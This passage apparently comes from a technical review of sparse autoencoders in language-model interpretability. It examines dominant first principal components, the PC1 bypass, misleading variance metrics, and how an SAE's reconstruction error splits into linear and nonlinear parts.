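Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active atoms from different random starting points and checked whether the same atoms reappeared. They counted an atom as shared if another run had an atom with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They ranked atoms by how much the model's cross-entropy, its average loss when predicting the next token, rose when they set that atom's coefficient to zero. About 47 of the 50 most important atoms in a GPT-2 SAE had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 random atoms.

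To see why, take an activation av, where v is the unit vector along PC1, and let u be any unit vector orthogonal to v. Define two atoms

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Their u parts cancel when they have equal coefficients, so

av = (a / (2 cos θ)) · (d₊ + d₋)

This holds for any u and any θ below 90 degrees, so infinitely many pairs of atoms rebuild the component exactly. A TopK SAE limits the number of active atoms but not the size of their coefficients, so its loss is the same for every pair as long as it has spare atoms. Delisle and Tan call such partly aligned atoms tiles. They found 38 to 106 tiles per SAE, about 1 per cent of the atoms in use, and at most 2.6 per cent of the tiles recurred in another run.

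The cancellation also makes tiles look too important. Removing one of the two atoms leaves a squared error of a²/(4 cos² θ), which is 8.3a² for θ = 80 degrees, while removing both leaves only a². Each tile therefore appears to matter more than the component the two build together. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, deleting only the part of each top-50 atom that was orthogonal to PC1 reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the rise in loss.

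A penalty on coefficient size favours a single atom along v, because the pair's coefficients add up to |a|/cos θ and the single atom's is |a|. Adding such a penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised from 6 to 95 per cent the share of top-50 atoms that recurred, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 per cent. SAEs with a ReLU and an ordinary ℓ₁ penalty had shared rates of 95 to 100 per cent in all eight models tested. The disagreement therefore comes from particular training objectives, and TopK, BatchTopK and some JumpReLU SAEs are prone to it.

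### What a high score can hide

PC1 also distorts the fraction of variance unexplained. Split the error e = x − x̂ into its part along v and the rest, e⊥. These are orthogonal, so

|e|² = (v·e)² + |e⊥|²

The squared distance of x from the average activation splits in the same way. Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. Summing over the activations and dividing by the total variance gives

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

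where FVU_PC1 is the unexplained fraction along v and FVU_content is the unexplained fraction in all other directions. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, less than 0.3 per cent of the total error lay along PC1, so the first term is negligible and

FVU_total ≈ (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

For GPT-2, w₁ was 0.9685 and the content FVU was 0.141, so the total FVU was 0.0315 × 0.141 = 0.0044. The SAE could be reported as explaining 99.6 per cent of the variance even though it missed 14 per cent of the variance outside PC1. For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ was 0.99888 and the content FVU was 0.330, so the total FVU was 0.00037. That SAE explained 99.96 per cent of the variance but missed a third of the variance outside PC1.

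A useful baseline decomposition keeps each activation's PC1 component exactly and replaces every other component with its average. Its FVU is 1 − w₁, so it explains 96.9 per cent of the variance in GPT-2 and 99.89 per cent in Qwen with one number per token.

Total FVU also depends on the length of the test passages. Delisle and Tan tested a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of 128 and 2,049 tokens. First tokens make up a smaller fraction of the longer passages, so PC1's share fell from 88 to 33 per cent. Total FVU rose from 0.024 to 0.119, although content FVU improved slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178.

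Content FVU can also mislead, because a few tokens with huge errors can dominate it. The SAEs released as Qwen Scope were trained without extremely large activations. Across all tokens, one of them had a total FVU of 0.23 but a content FVU of 20.8, far worse than guessing the average. When Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8 per cent of tokens with the largest activations, the content FVU fell to 0.34. Anyone who evaluates an SAE should report the content FVU both with and without these tokens.

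### Peeling the component before training

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call a bypass, has four steps:

1. Compute the average activation and PC1 from the training data.
2. Subtract the average and the PC1 component from every activation.
3. Train the SAE on the remainder.
4. Add the exact PC1 component and the average back to the SAE's output before passing it to the model.

The last step is essential. Setting the PC1 coefficient to its average raised cross-entropy from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen and from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2. But GPT-2's loss stayed at 3.93 when each token received the average coefficient for its position. GPT-2's predictions therefore depend on how this component varies with position, and hardly at all on how it varies with the text.

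| Model | Variance on PC1 | Top-50 atoms shared, standard → bypass | Content FVU, standard → bypass | Added cross-entropy, standard → bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 5.5% → 73% | 0.141 → 0.137 | 0.081 → 0.074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 6% → 92% | 0.227 → 0.223 | 0.108 → 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 39.5% → 94.5% | 0.255 → 0.243 | 0.089 → 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% → 99.5% | 0.330 → 0.218 | 0.115 → 0.065 |
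| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 92% → 94.5% | 0.217 → 0.215 | 0.080 → 0.078 |

In all the affected models, the shared rate among the top 50 rose, from a range of 4 to 39.5 per cent to a range of 73 to 99.5 per cent. Reconstruction improved much less, except in Qwen. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active atoms in the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen overlapped with PC1. On ordinary tokens, about 27 did in Qwen's SAE, compared with 3 in GPT-2's, so the bypass freed far more atoms in Qwen.

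The bypass stores one extra number per token, but that explains little of Qwen's gain. With 63 atoms plus the PC1 coefficient, 99.4 per cent of Qwen's improvement in content FVU remained. In three other models, 68 to 80 per cent of the improvement remained.

In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11 per cent of the variance, and the bypass lowered the shared rate slightly, from 96 to 92 per cent. A dominant PC1 doesn't guarantee a large gain. In the vision model DINOv2, PC1 holds 96 per cent of the variance, but the bypass reduced the content FVU only from 0.343 to 0.333. Across the language models, the accuracy of classifiers that used 20 atoms changed by less than one percentage point on average. Between 44 and 68 per cent of all atoms recurred whether or not the SAEs used the bypass. The bypass therefore makes the top of the ranking reproducible but doesn't fix the wider instability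 of SAEs.

An existing SAE's ranking can get most of the benefit without retraining. Delisle and Tan excluded every atom whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01, which removed 0.7 to 3.9 per cent of the atoms in use. Between 77.5 and 96 per cent of the new top 50 recurred. They also tried to change a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 atoms. This never worked with the original ranking in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After the exclusion it worked in 9, 32 and 4 per cent of cases respectively, which still doesn't make the rankings very useful for this task.

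### Why this first peel is safe

PC1 is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, so projecting it out leaves the other components unchanged. In the middle of Pythia-160M, PC1 holds 92.4 per cent of the variance and the second component holds 0.7 per cent. With a gap this large, the calculation that gave a tilt of 32 degrees for two nearly equal variances gives about 0.05 degrees. The bypass also computes PC1's coefficient exactly, whereas an SAE's encoder estimates it.

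These findings do not make PC1 an interpretable feature. Delisle and Tan trained linear classifiers on four text-classification tasks, using either the whole activations or the activations with PC1 removed. The average accuracy differed by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. Removing PC1 therefore took away most of the variance but almost none of the information useful for these tasks.

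### Peeling more than one direction

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, subtract much more than one direction. They use the activation h at an earlier layer to predict the activation h′ at a later one, and train the later layer's SAE on the remainder:

r = h′ − (Ah + c)

Here A is a matrix and c a vector, both fitted by regression. The method rebuilds the later activation by applying A and c to the reconstruction of the earlier one and adding the SAE's reconstruction of r. This is meant to stop the later SAE from using atoms to represent information that an earlier layer already contained.

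In Pythia-1.4B, Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at four layers with reconstructions from either ReSAEs or ordinary SAEs. The ReSAEs explained less of the variance, 78 to 86 per cent compared with 82 to 90. But when every SAE received activations from the unmodified model, the ReSAEs preserved the model's predictions better at every sparsity level. With 320 active atoms, their reconstructions gave a cross-entropy of 2.40, close to the original 2.26. When each replacement instead affected the input to the next SAE, ordinary SAEs preserved predictions better with few active atoms, and ReSAEs did so with 160 or 320.

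The results on Gemma 2 9B were stronger. Replacing several layers in sequence raised the cross-entropy by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAEs, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs. In sparse probing on the same model, a single atom gave an accuracy of 84.0 per cent with ReSAEs, compared with 78.6 per cent with ordinary SAEs. On Pythia, however, ReSAEs usually did worse than ordinary SAEs at removing an unwanted correlation without damaging the rest of the classification.

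It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from removing information that the network carries forward. Once an early layer has written massive activations, later layers tend to keep them, so the regression may predict much of PC1. Poduval and colleagues did not test a PC1 bypass. Their reconstruction of the fourth layer also uses active atoms from all four SAEs, while an ordinary SAE uses only its own. The comparison is fair when all four layers are replaced, but uneven at a single layer.

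If a later layer's ReSAE dictionary has no atom for French text, the layer may still represent French, because the regression could have removed that feature. The regression also removes anything new the later layer computes if it correlates linearly with the earlier activation. ReSAE is therefore better suited to replacing several layers at once than to listing what a layer represents.

Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, use training to choose which directions to remove. Alongside the SAE, they add a linear path that compresses the activation to a few numbers and expands them again, so the SAE only has to reconstruct the rest. They want the path to absorb structure that would otherwise produce dense atoms, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines as atoms active on more than a tenth of tokens. On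 layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a path with 24 dimensions reduced the number of dense atoms by up to 84 per cent and improved sparse probing.

Unlike PC1, this dense part contains a lot of information about the text. Removing it lowered the accuracy of a topic classifier from 98.7 per cent to chance, while removing 2,048 topic-related atoms from a sparse dictionary barely changed it. The dictionary is cleaner, but the dense part now holds meaningful information that nobody has decomposed.

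Removing the trained linear path's contribution multiplied the model's cross-entropy by 7.5, while removing the top 24 principal components multiplied it by 2.8, although the two sets of directions nearly coincide. Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that the path is causally important. The gap could also arise because the two removals subtract different amounts, since a trained linear path need not be an exact projection. Comparing projections onto the two subspaces would distinguish these explanations.

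### Comparing measures of what is left

FVU measures how well a decomposition rebuilds activations. To find out how much the missing part matters to the model, researchers often replace the original activations with the reconstructions and measure the rise in cross-entropy. This rise is an absolute amount, and many papers convert it into a share called loss recovered:

(L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_model)

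L_model is the original loss, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_ablated is the loss when the activation is removed. Shi and colleagues point out that some papers remove the activation by setting it to zero and others by substituting its average, so their scores aren't comparable. For example, if the original loss is 3.0 and the SAE raises it to 3.1, the SAE recovers 98.9 per cent when setting the activation to zero gives a loss of 12. If substituting the average gives a loss of 8, the same SAE recovers 98.0 per cent, and the unrecovered share almost doubles.

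Cross-entropy and total FVU can also rank SAEs differently. Delisle and Tan trained one group of Qwen SAEs on whitened activations, which they had rescaled to make the variances of the principal components more equal. These SAEs had 2.4 times the total FVU of standard SAEs, but their content FVU was 39 per cent lower, and the model's cross-entropy loss with their reconstructions was 2.465, compared with 2.505 for standard SAEs. In this case, content FVU ranked the two groups in the same order as cross-entropy.

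A direction with large variance can also take up many atoms even if it has little effect on behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which the direction of greatest variance had no functional effect at positions after the first. An SAE trained to reconstruct the activations used 593 atoms for this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

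Attribution graphs provide another measure. To build one for a prompt, researchers replace parts of the model with transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a component's output from its input. They then trace how the active atoms influence one another and the final output. Whatever the transcoders fail to predict enters the graph as error nodes. The replacement score is the share of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that avoid all error nodes.

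In an 18-layer model, transcoders that each covered one layer scored 0.37, while a cross-layer transcoder of the same total size scored 0.61. This looks like a large reduction in error. But the completeness score, which measures error on individual connections, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, while the average path shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3. If every step independently avoided error at the rate given by the completeness score, the chance that a whole path avoided it would be

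0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the single-layer transcoders

0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder

These values are close to the measured scores, so shorter paths could account for most of the improvement. The replacement score therefore depends on both how many steps the graph contains and how much each step misses.

Shi and colleagues collect several published figures that people have used to describe an SAE's dark matter, or the unexplained part of a model more generally:

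| What the figure counts | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | at least 65% explained |
| Variance of the activations | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | FVU approaches 0.186 as the SAE widens, by extrapolation |
| Weighted paths in attribution graphs | an 18-layer model | 39% pass through error nodes |
| Prompts for which the researchers found the explanation satisfying | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about a quarter |

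These figures of 35, 19, 39 and 75 per cent have different denominators, and no known formula converts one into another, so they don't show how much of a model remains unexplained. A path can pass through a small error node at a crucial step, and a large error may have no effect on a given prompt. Even the two variance figures describe different situations. The figure of 0.186 comes from extending a fitted curve to an infinitely wide SAE, while the same curve gives an FVU of about 0.31 at 16,384 atoms and 0.22 at a million. The Claude figure describes SAEs that researchers trained.

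### When to stop peeling

The simplest stopping rule is to extract a fixed number of parts. This makes the amount of computation predictable and comparisons easy, but it gives a simple token as many parts as a complicated one. When the user is also learning the dictionary, the number affects which atoms are learned. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which too few active atoms encouraged mixtures of correlated features, while too many allowed other faulty mixtures.

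An error threshold lets the number of atoms vary between inputs. For image representations, *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses reconstruction error to tune the number of atoms for each image by binary search, with a minimum of 650. OMP can calculate the error after every pick, so a user could instead run it once and stop at the threshold. OMP never needs more picks than the representation has dimensions, so a minimum of 650 is only a meaningful limit if there are many more dimensions than that.

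A relative threshold stops the peeling too early when the activations contain a massive component. Delisle and Tan's figures for GPT-2 imply that a token with a massive activation has a squared length of about 9 million along PC1, while the variance outside PC1 is about 4,000 per token. A rule that stops once the residual falls below 1 per cent of the squared length would stop at about 90,000 on such a token. It would therefore stop after removing PC1, even if the token's squared length outside PC1 were 20 times the usual amount. Peeling PC1 first and setting the threshold relative to what remains avoids this problem.

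Another rule is to stop when the algorithm picks the same atom twice. This is sound for OMP, which can repeat an atom only when the dictionary can't explain any more of the residual. In plain matching pursuit, a repeated pick may legitimately correct the atom's coefficient. With two atoms that overlap by 0.9, the third pick repeats the first, and stopping there leaves 81 per cent of the squared length that remained after the first pick. Refitting the coefficients at that point would remove this error.

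When peeling principal components, one can also check whether another round still improves the result the user cares about. Delisle and Tan removed increasing numbers of components from Pythia-160M before training SAEs:

| Components removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-50 atoms shared | 4% | 86% | 90% | 84% | 80% | 74% | 84% |

Removing the first component gave almost all of the benefit. Each figure comes from comparing two SAEs, and a single atom changes it by two percentage points, so the rise to 90 per cent is weak evidence that removing a second component helps.

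### Comparing the remainder with noise

A more general rule is to stop when the next part is no larger than noise would produce. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, applies this rule to principal components. The user generates random data of the same size, often by shuffling each coordinate separately across tokens, and keeps only the components that are larger than their counterparts in the random data.

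Noise can produce surprisingly large components when activations are scarce. With N tokens and n independent coordinates of equal variance, the largest component has about

(1 + √(n/N))²

times the average variance. For 4,096 coordinates and 10,000 tokens this is 2.7, and for a million tokens it is 1.13. With a large dataset, many components pass the test. Passing means that the coordinates are correlated, not that the component is a feature.

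Massive activations can make the test err in the other direction. If a massive activation occupied a single coordinate, shuffling would leave that coordinate's variance unchanged. The largest component would then be as large in the shuffled data as in the real data, and parallel analysis would reject it. Scaling all coordinates to equal variance prevents this, but it can change the components. The user should also repeat the test after each peel, because a dominant component can make all the later ones look small.

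An untrained network gives a more demanding baseline. In three randomly initialized copies of Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held about 4 per cent of the variance at layer 6. Its share would be 0.13 per cent if the variance were equal in all 768 dimensions, which means that much of the structure in activations exists before training. In the trained model, the second component holds 0.7 per cent of the total variance but 9 per cent of what remains after PC1 is removed, more than twice PC1's share in the untrained network.

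For matching pursuit, the natural baseline is the share of squared length that the best match from a dictionary of random directions removes, calculated earlier as 0.4 per cent for 16,384 atoms. A pick that removes no more than that is weak evidence of structure. Real residuals have preferred directions, which this calculation assumes are absent, so it is better to draw the random atoms from a distribution with the residual's covariance, which raises the threshold.

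The peel also needs a control. On DINOv2, Delisle and Tan bypassed a random direction, which left the content FVU at 0.344, practically the same as the standard SAE's 0.343. Bypassing PC1 lowered it to 0.333, a small improvement that was not simply a result of removing a direction. They also tested crosscoders, dictionaries that reconstruct two sets of activations together. Bypassing PC1 in both sets raised the shared rate among the top 50 atoms from about 3 per cent to between 83 and 93 per cent, while bypassing random directions left it between 1 and 3 per cent.

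Training SAEs on pure noise tests whether a falling error curve reflects structure. According to Shi and colleagues, Gao and colleagues compared SAEs trained on GPT-2 small's activations with SAEs trained on Gaussian noise of the same dimension. The error scaled as the number of atoms to the power of −0.26 for GPT-2 and about −0.04 for the noise. Ignoring any constant term, doubling the number of atoms reduces the error by about 16 per cent for GPT-2 and 3 per cent for the noise. If the error on a real residual falls as slowly as it does on noise, more atoms are unlikely to help much.

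Random dictionaries are also a check on scores other than reconstruction. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with frozen or nearly frozen random directions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability and 0.69 on sparse probing with one atom, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. The rest of each SAE was still trained, so these controls were not entirely random. In a separate test that used atoms to control how GPT-2 completes a sentence, SAEs with frozen random atoms did markedly worse than trained ones. This kind of intervention is therefore a better test of learned directions than either score.

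## Splitting an SAE's residual into kinds of error

Gao and colleagues found that SAEs improve with width much faster on real activations than on noise. The improvement slows down, however, and they fitted the error with a power law plus a constant that remains however many atoms the SAE has. They suspected that activations contain dense structure, such as Gaussian noise, that a few active atoms can't rebuild. Engels and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) studied the error vectors and tried to sort them by cause.

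### Three causes of error

Their model of an activation adds one term to the usual sum of features:

x = Σ fᵢwᵢ + dense(x)

The dense term covers anything that isn't a sparse sum of directions, such as noise or the onion codes of small recurrent networks. The SAE learns some of the features, with estimated strengths f̂ᵢ and directions ŵᵢ, and its reconstruction x̂ is the sum of f̂ᵢŵᵢ over these. The error is then

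x − x̂ = Σ fᵢwᵢ (absent features) + dense(x) + Σ (fᵢwᵢ − f̂ᵢŵᵢ) (learned features)

Absent features are those for which the SAE has no atom. The last sum is the introduced error, which arises when the SAE has an atom for a feature but gets its direction or coefficient wrong. Engels and colleagues define this term as f̂ᵢŵᵢ − fᵢwᵢ and add it, but the total error is x − x̂, so the term has the wrong sign. The mistake doesn't affect their measurements, but it would affect anyone who computes the terms separately.

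The model assumes that an SAE learns the most common features and gives each one an atom. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 atoms and a matching L0. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. When some features were much more common than others, every type of SAE recovered only the most common ones. SAEs are therefore more likely to learn common features, but they can reconstruct activations well even when their atoms don't match features. If an atom blends several features, the model has no clear rule for dividing the atom's error between absent features and introduced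 error.

Related features also make the kinds of error harder to separate. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions on what an optimal dictionary can leave in the residual, assuming an ℓ₁ penalty and an ideal encoder. A feature can stay in the residual if, for every atom, the feature's strength varies widely while that atom is inactive. But if the dictionary has an atom for dogs and none for labradors, tilting the dog atom towards the labrador direction can always reduce the loss, because labradors never occur without dogs. This is true even if the two directions are orthogonal.

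For example, suppose a fifth of dog tokens are labradors and both features have strength 1. Ignoring the penalty, the best tilt adds 0.2 of the labrador direction to the dog atom. The error along that direction is then 0.8 for labradors and −0.2 for other dogs. The mean squared error per dog token falls from 0.2 to 0.16. The SAE still lacks a labrador feature, and compensating for this has introduced an error on other dogs, such as poodles.

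### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset, through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of these and scored it on the other 97,000. The SAEs came from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

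| What they predicted | From what | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the error | the activation | 70–95% |
| The error vector | the activation | 15–72% |
| Squared length of a larger SAE's error | squared length of a smaller SAE's error | high, but lower the more the sizes differ |

The first result is less strange than it looks, because a linear probe can predict squared length exactly in a simple case. Suppose a vector is Σ fᵢwᵢ, where the feature directions wᵢ are orthogonal unit vectors and each fᵢ is either 0 or a fixed strength sᵢ. Its squared length is Σ fᵢ². Its inner product with the probe Σ sᵢwᵢ is Σ sᵢfᵢ, which equals Σ fᵢ² because each fᵢ is either 0 or sᵢ.

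If the strengths vary, the prediction is only approximate. For independent strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the correlation is 3/√11, or 0.90, so the probe explains 82 per cent of the variance. Engels and colleagues give the correlation as 0.73, which doesn't follow from their own formulas. They tested the idea on SAE reconstructions, whose atoms are known. The probe's inner product with each atom was close to that atom's average coefficient, as predicted.

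They therefore treat a predictable norm as a sign that the error consists of nearly orthogonal features the SAE hasn't learned. The prediction was poor in the first few layers, good through most of the network, and much worse in the last few layers. It was also less accurate for wider and sparser SAEs. In Gemma 2 9B, the full activation predicted the error's size much better than the activation's norm, the number of active atoms or the model's loss did. It also predicted the size better than the token's identity did, except in the first few layers.

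The explained share of the error vector fell as the SAE became wider or its L0 rose. The paper's abstract gives this share as "about half" of the error, but Shi and colleagues caution that an R² averaged over coordinates is not a share of the total variance. If one coordinate of the error has a variance of 99 and an R² of 0.2, and another has a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.8, the average R² is 0.5, but the regression explains only 21 per cent of the total variance.

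The comparison between SAEs used a single multiplier for all tokens. This worked, which means larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. The SAEs were for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and had an L0 of about 60.

### Linear error, nonlinear error and the flat line

The second regression gives the two labels. Let Mx + c be the best linear prediction of the error, with M a matrix and c a constant vector. This prediction is the linear error, and the rest of the error is the nonlinear error. Its size relative to the activations is

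FVU_nonlinear = (sum of |x − x̂ − (Mx + c)|² over the activations) / (sum of |x − x̄|² over the activations)

If the errors average zero and R² is a share of total variance, this equals FVU × (1 − R²). It has the same denominator as ordinary FVU, so a dominant first principal component of the kind Delisle and Tan studied can make both look small.

Engels and colleagues looked most closely at two middle layers, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In these layers, FVU_nonlinear stayed roughly constant as the SAEs became wider at a fixed L0, but fell as L0 rose. On individual tokens, too, the linear error shrank with width while the nonlinear error mostly did not. In four other layers, FVU_nonlinear fell somewhat with width, but the researchers had few SAEs to check this with.

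For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the total as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · N^(−0.317)

where N is the number of atoms. At 16,384 atoms the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal, so the nonlinear part is roughly half of the total of 0.31, or 0.155. If it stays there, the linear share of the error falls from a half to less than a third at a million atoms, where the total is 0.22.

Engels and colleagues attribute the part that disappears as N grows, about 0.125 at 16,384 atoms, to absent features, and the flat part mostly to introduced error. The gap between the fitted floor and the flat part, about 0.03 here, is linear error that remains at any width, which they attribute to the dense term.

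Both the floor and the flat line have other possible explanations. A wider SAE has more atoms, but at a fixed L0 it may use only about 60 of them per token. If part of the error comes from leaving out weak features that the SAE has learned, adding atoms may not reduce it, but raising L0 should. That matches the pattern for FVU_nonlinear, and it could occur even if an SAE could learn everything in the activations.

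Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, refitted the scaling law on different text, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. They could estimate a floor at only six layers, including layer 20 of the 9B model. Within each model, the floor was higher at layers where the activations varied locally in more independent directions (a higher intrinsic dimension) and lay on a more curved surface. Layer 20 had the highest intrinsic dimension of the three layers they fitted in the 9B model, and so the highest floor. The value of 0.186 may therefore be a poor guide to other layers.

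They also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature varied independently. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension mainly determined how quickly error fell as the SAE got wider, and curvature mainly determined the error at the largest width. SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. So an error floor can also appear because a dictionary has to approximate something curved with a few straight pieces.

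Infinitely many atoms could remove this error entirely, contrary to what Zaher and colleagues argue. The dictionary could contain an atom along every possible activation and rebuild each one exactly with that atom alone. Dorrell reaches the same limit for an optimal dictionary, apart from a small error that the sparsity penalty allows. On a circle with evenly spaced atoms and one active atom at a time, the worst error is 9.5 per cent of the squared length with 10 atoms and 0.1 per cent with 100.

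The number of atoms needed to cover a surface grows exponentially with its dimension. On a surface with 20 dimensions, halving the distance between neighbouring atoms takes about a million times as many atoms. An error that falls this slowly would look like a floor at any width anyone can train. Gemma Scope's widest SAEs also received less training relative to their size, which can flatten the curve of error against width too. Zaher and colleagues conclude only that extra width reduces the remaining error slowly over the widths they could study.

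### What nonlinear error measures

Some algebra shows what the regression separates. Let L(x̂) be the best linear prediction of the reconstruction from the activation. The best linear prediction of x from x is x itself, so the best prediction of the error x − x̂ is x − L(x̂). Subtracting this from the actual error leaves

nonlinear error = L(x̂) − x̂

Nonlinear error is, apart from its sign, the part of the SAE's output that isn't a linear function of its input. This holds exactly on the data used to fit the regression and approximately on new data. A reconstruction from principal components has no nonlinear error, however few components the user keeps, and neither does a perfect reconstruction.

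If an SAE shrinks every activation by 10%, so that x̂ = 0.9x, the error is 0.1x and the regression predicts it perfectly with M = 0.1I. All of the error is linear, even though the SAE captures every feature and dense term. The norm test also gives a high score, because |0.1x|² = 0.01|x|², and Engels and colleagues could predict |x|² almost perfectly from x.

They considered shrinkage because Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 per cent shorter than the activations. If uniform shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point along x, with a cosine near 1. The cosine was about 0.5, which rules that out but still allows for shrinkage that affects some features more than others. For example, if an activation consists of equally strong orthogonal features and the SAE shrinks only a quarter of them, all by the same percentage, the cosine is also 0.5.

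The shorter reconstructions are not strong evidence of shrinkage. When the error is orthogonal to the reconstruction, |x̂|² = |x|² − |x − x̂|², so a reconstruction 10 per cent shorter than the activation has an error with 19 per cent of the activation's squared length. Missing features alone could cause an error of that size.

Now suppose the SAE knows a feature perfectly but ignores it when it is weak. Let the strength f be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the SAE return f if it is at least 0.3 and zero otherwise. The error e equals f below 0.3 and zero above it, so

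mean of e = 0.3²/2 = 0.045

mean of e² = 0.3³/3 = 0.009

variance of e = 0.009 − 0.045² = 0.006975

covariance of e and f = 0.009 − 0.045 · 0.5 = −0.0135

The variance of f is 1/12, and the share of the error's variance that a linear function of f explains is

R² = 0.0135² / (0.006975 · 1/12) = 0.31

The other 69 per cent counts as nonlinear error, although the feature is linear and the SAE has an atom for it. Even the 31 per cent is misleading, because the regression has a negative slope although the error grows with f below the threshold. The slope is negative because stronger features are more likely to clear the threshold. If the feature is active on only 1 per cent of tokens, with the same distribution of strengths, the linear share drops to 3 per cent.

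The always-active version also does badly on the norm test, where a linear function of f explains 18 per cent of the variance of e². A user who followed the original interpretation would therefore conclude that this error doesn't consist of features. JumpReLU SAEs, including those in Gemma Scope, have thresholds of this kind.

The opposite mistake is possible when features overlap. Take an opposite pair again, x = f₁ − f₂, with both features rare and of strength 1. An SAE that has only f₁ can recover f₁ almost perfectly with a ReLU. The error it leaves is −f₂, which comes from the absent feature and includes almost no introduced error. But a linear function of x explains only about half of the error's variance, because x also varies with f₁.

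| What the SAE does | Cause of the error | Linear share of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Returns 0.9x | introduced | 100% |
| Drops a known feature below 0.3, always active | introduced | 31% |
| Drops a known feature below 0.3, active on 1% of tokens | introduced | 3% |
| Lacks one of two opposite features | absent feature | about 50% |
| Lacks a feature orthogonal to all the others | absent feature | 100% |
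| Tilts its dog atom towards labradors | both | 100% |

According to Engels and colleagues, the split would work if the introduced error were impossible to predict linearly and the absent features and dense term lay in a subspace orthogonal to the learned features. The regression would then recover everything except the introduced error. Shrinkage breaks the first condition. Superposition can break the second, because an SAE with 16,384 atoms can easily span all 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B's activations, leaving no orthogonal subspace.

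### Two synthetic checks

To test the split on vectors with known components, Engels and colleagues treated the reconstructions of one Gemma Scope SAE as new activations x′ and passed them through the same SAE. They disabled atoms to imitate absent features, added Gaussian noise to x′ to imitate the dense term, and added Gaussian noise to the SAE's output to imitate introduced error. They then estimated the dense and introduced terms as they had for the real activations.

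| | Estimated dense term | Estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to x′ | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Noise added to the SAE's output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The entries are correlations, and they show that the method recovers the amounts well in this setting. But the noise added to the output is independent, so by construction it cannot be predicted from x′. The check therefore supports the method when introduced error is nonlinear, but provides little evidence about shrinkage, thresholds or tilted atoms.

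Their other check failed. They built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and simulated an SAE by removing some of the features. Because the data had no noise, the remaining features plus the linear error should have explained the same share of the variance however many features they removed. Instead, the share formed a parabola with its lowest point in the middle.

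They suggest that random vectors lack the structure of real SAE atoms. The formula for nonlinear error gives a more specific explanation. Let a be the share of the activation's variance that belongs to the removed features, and e the resulting error. With so many random directions, the removed and remaining features both spread their variance almost evenly over every dimension. The best linear prediction of e is then ax, up to a constant, and it misses e by

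e − ax = (1 − a)e − ax̂

If e and x̂ are independent, the variances of the two terms add, which gives

FVU_nonlinear = (1 − a)²a + a²(1 − a) = a(1 − a)

This is a parabola that peaks at a = 0.5, where a quarter of the variance counts as nonlinear error. All of that error comes from absent features, because the simulation had no other source.

The formula shows how large this effect can be, although real features are not random directions. At an FVU of 0.31 it gives 0.21, more than the 0.155 estimated for Gemma's layer 20, so absent features in superposition could produce all of the nonlinear error at that width. But the formula also predicts a decline to 0.17 at a million atoms, while the measured value hardly changed, so the random model doesn't fit the whole curve. Engels and colleagues describe the failed check in an appendix, but it deserves more weight than the one that worked, because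 superposition predicts heavy overlap.

### How different are the two components?

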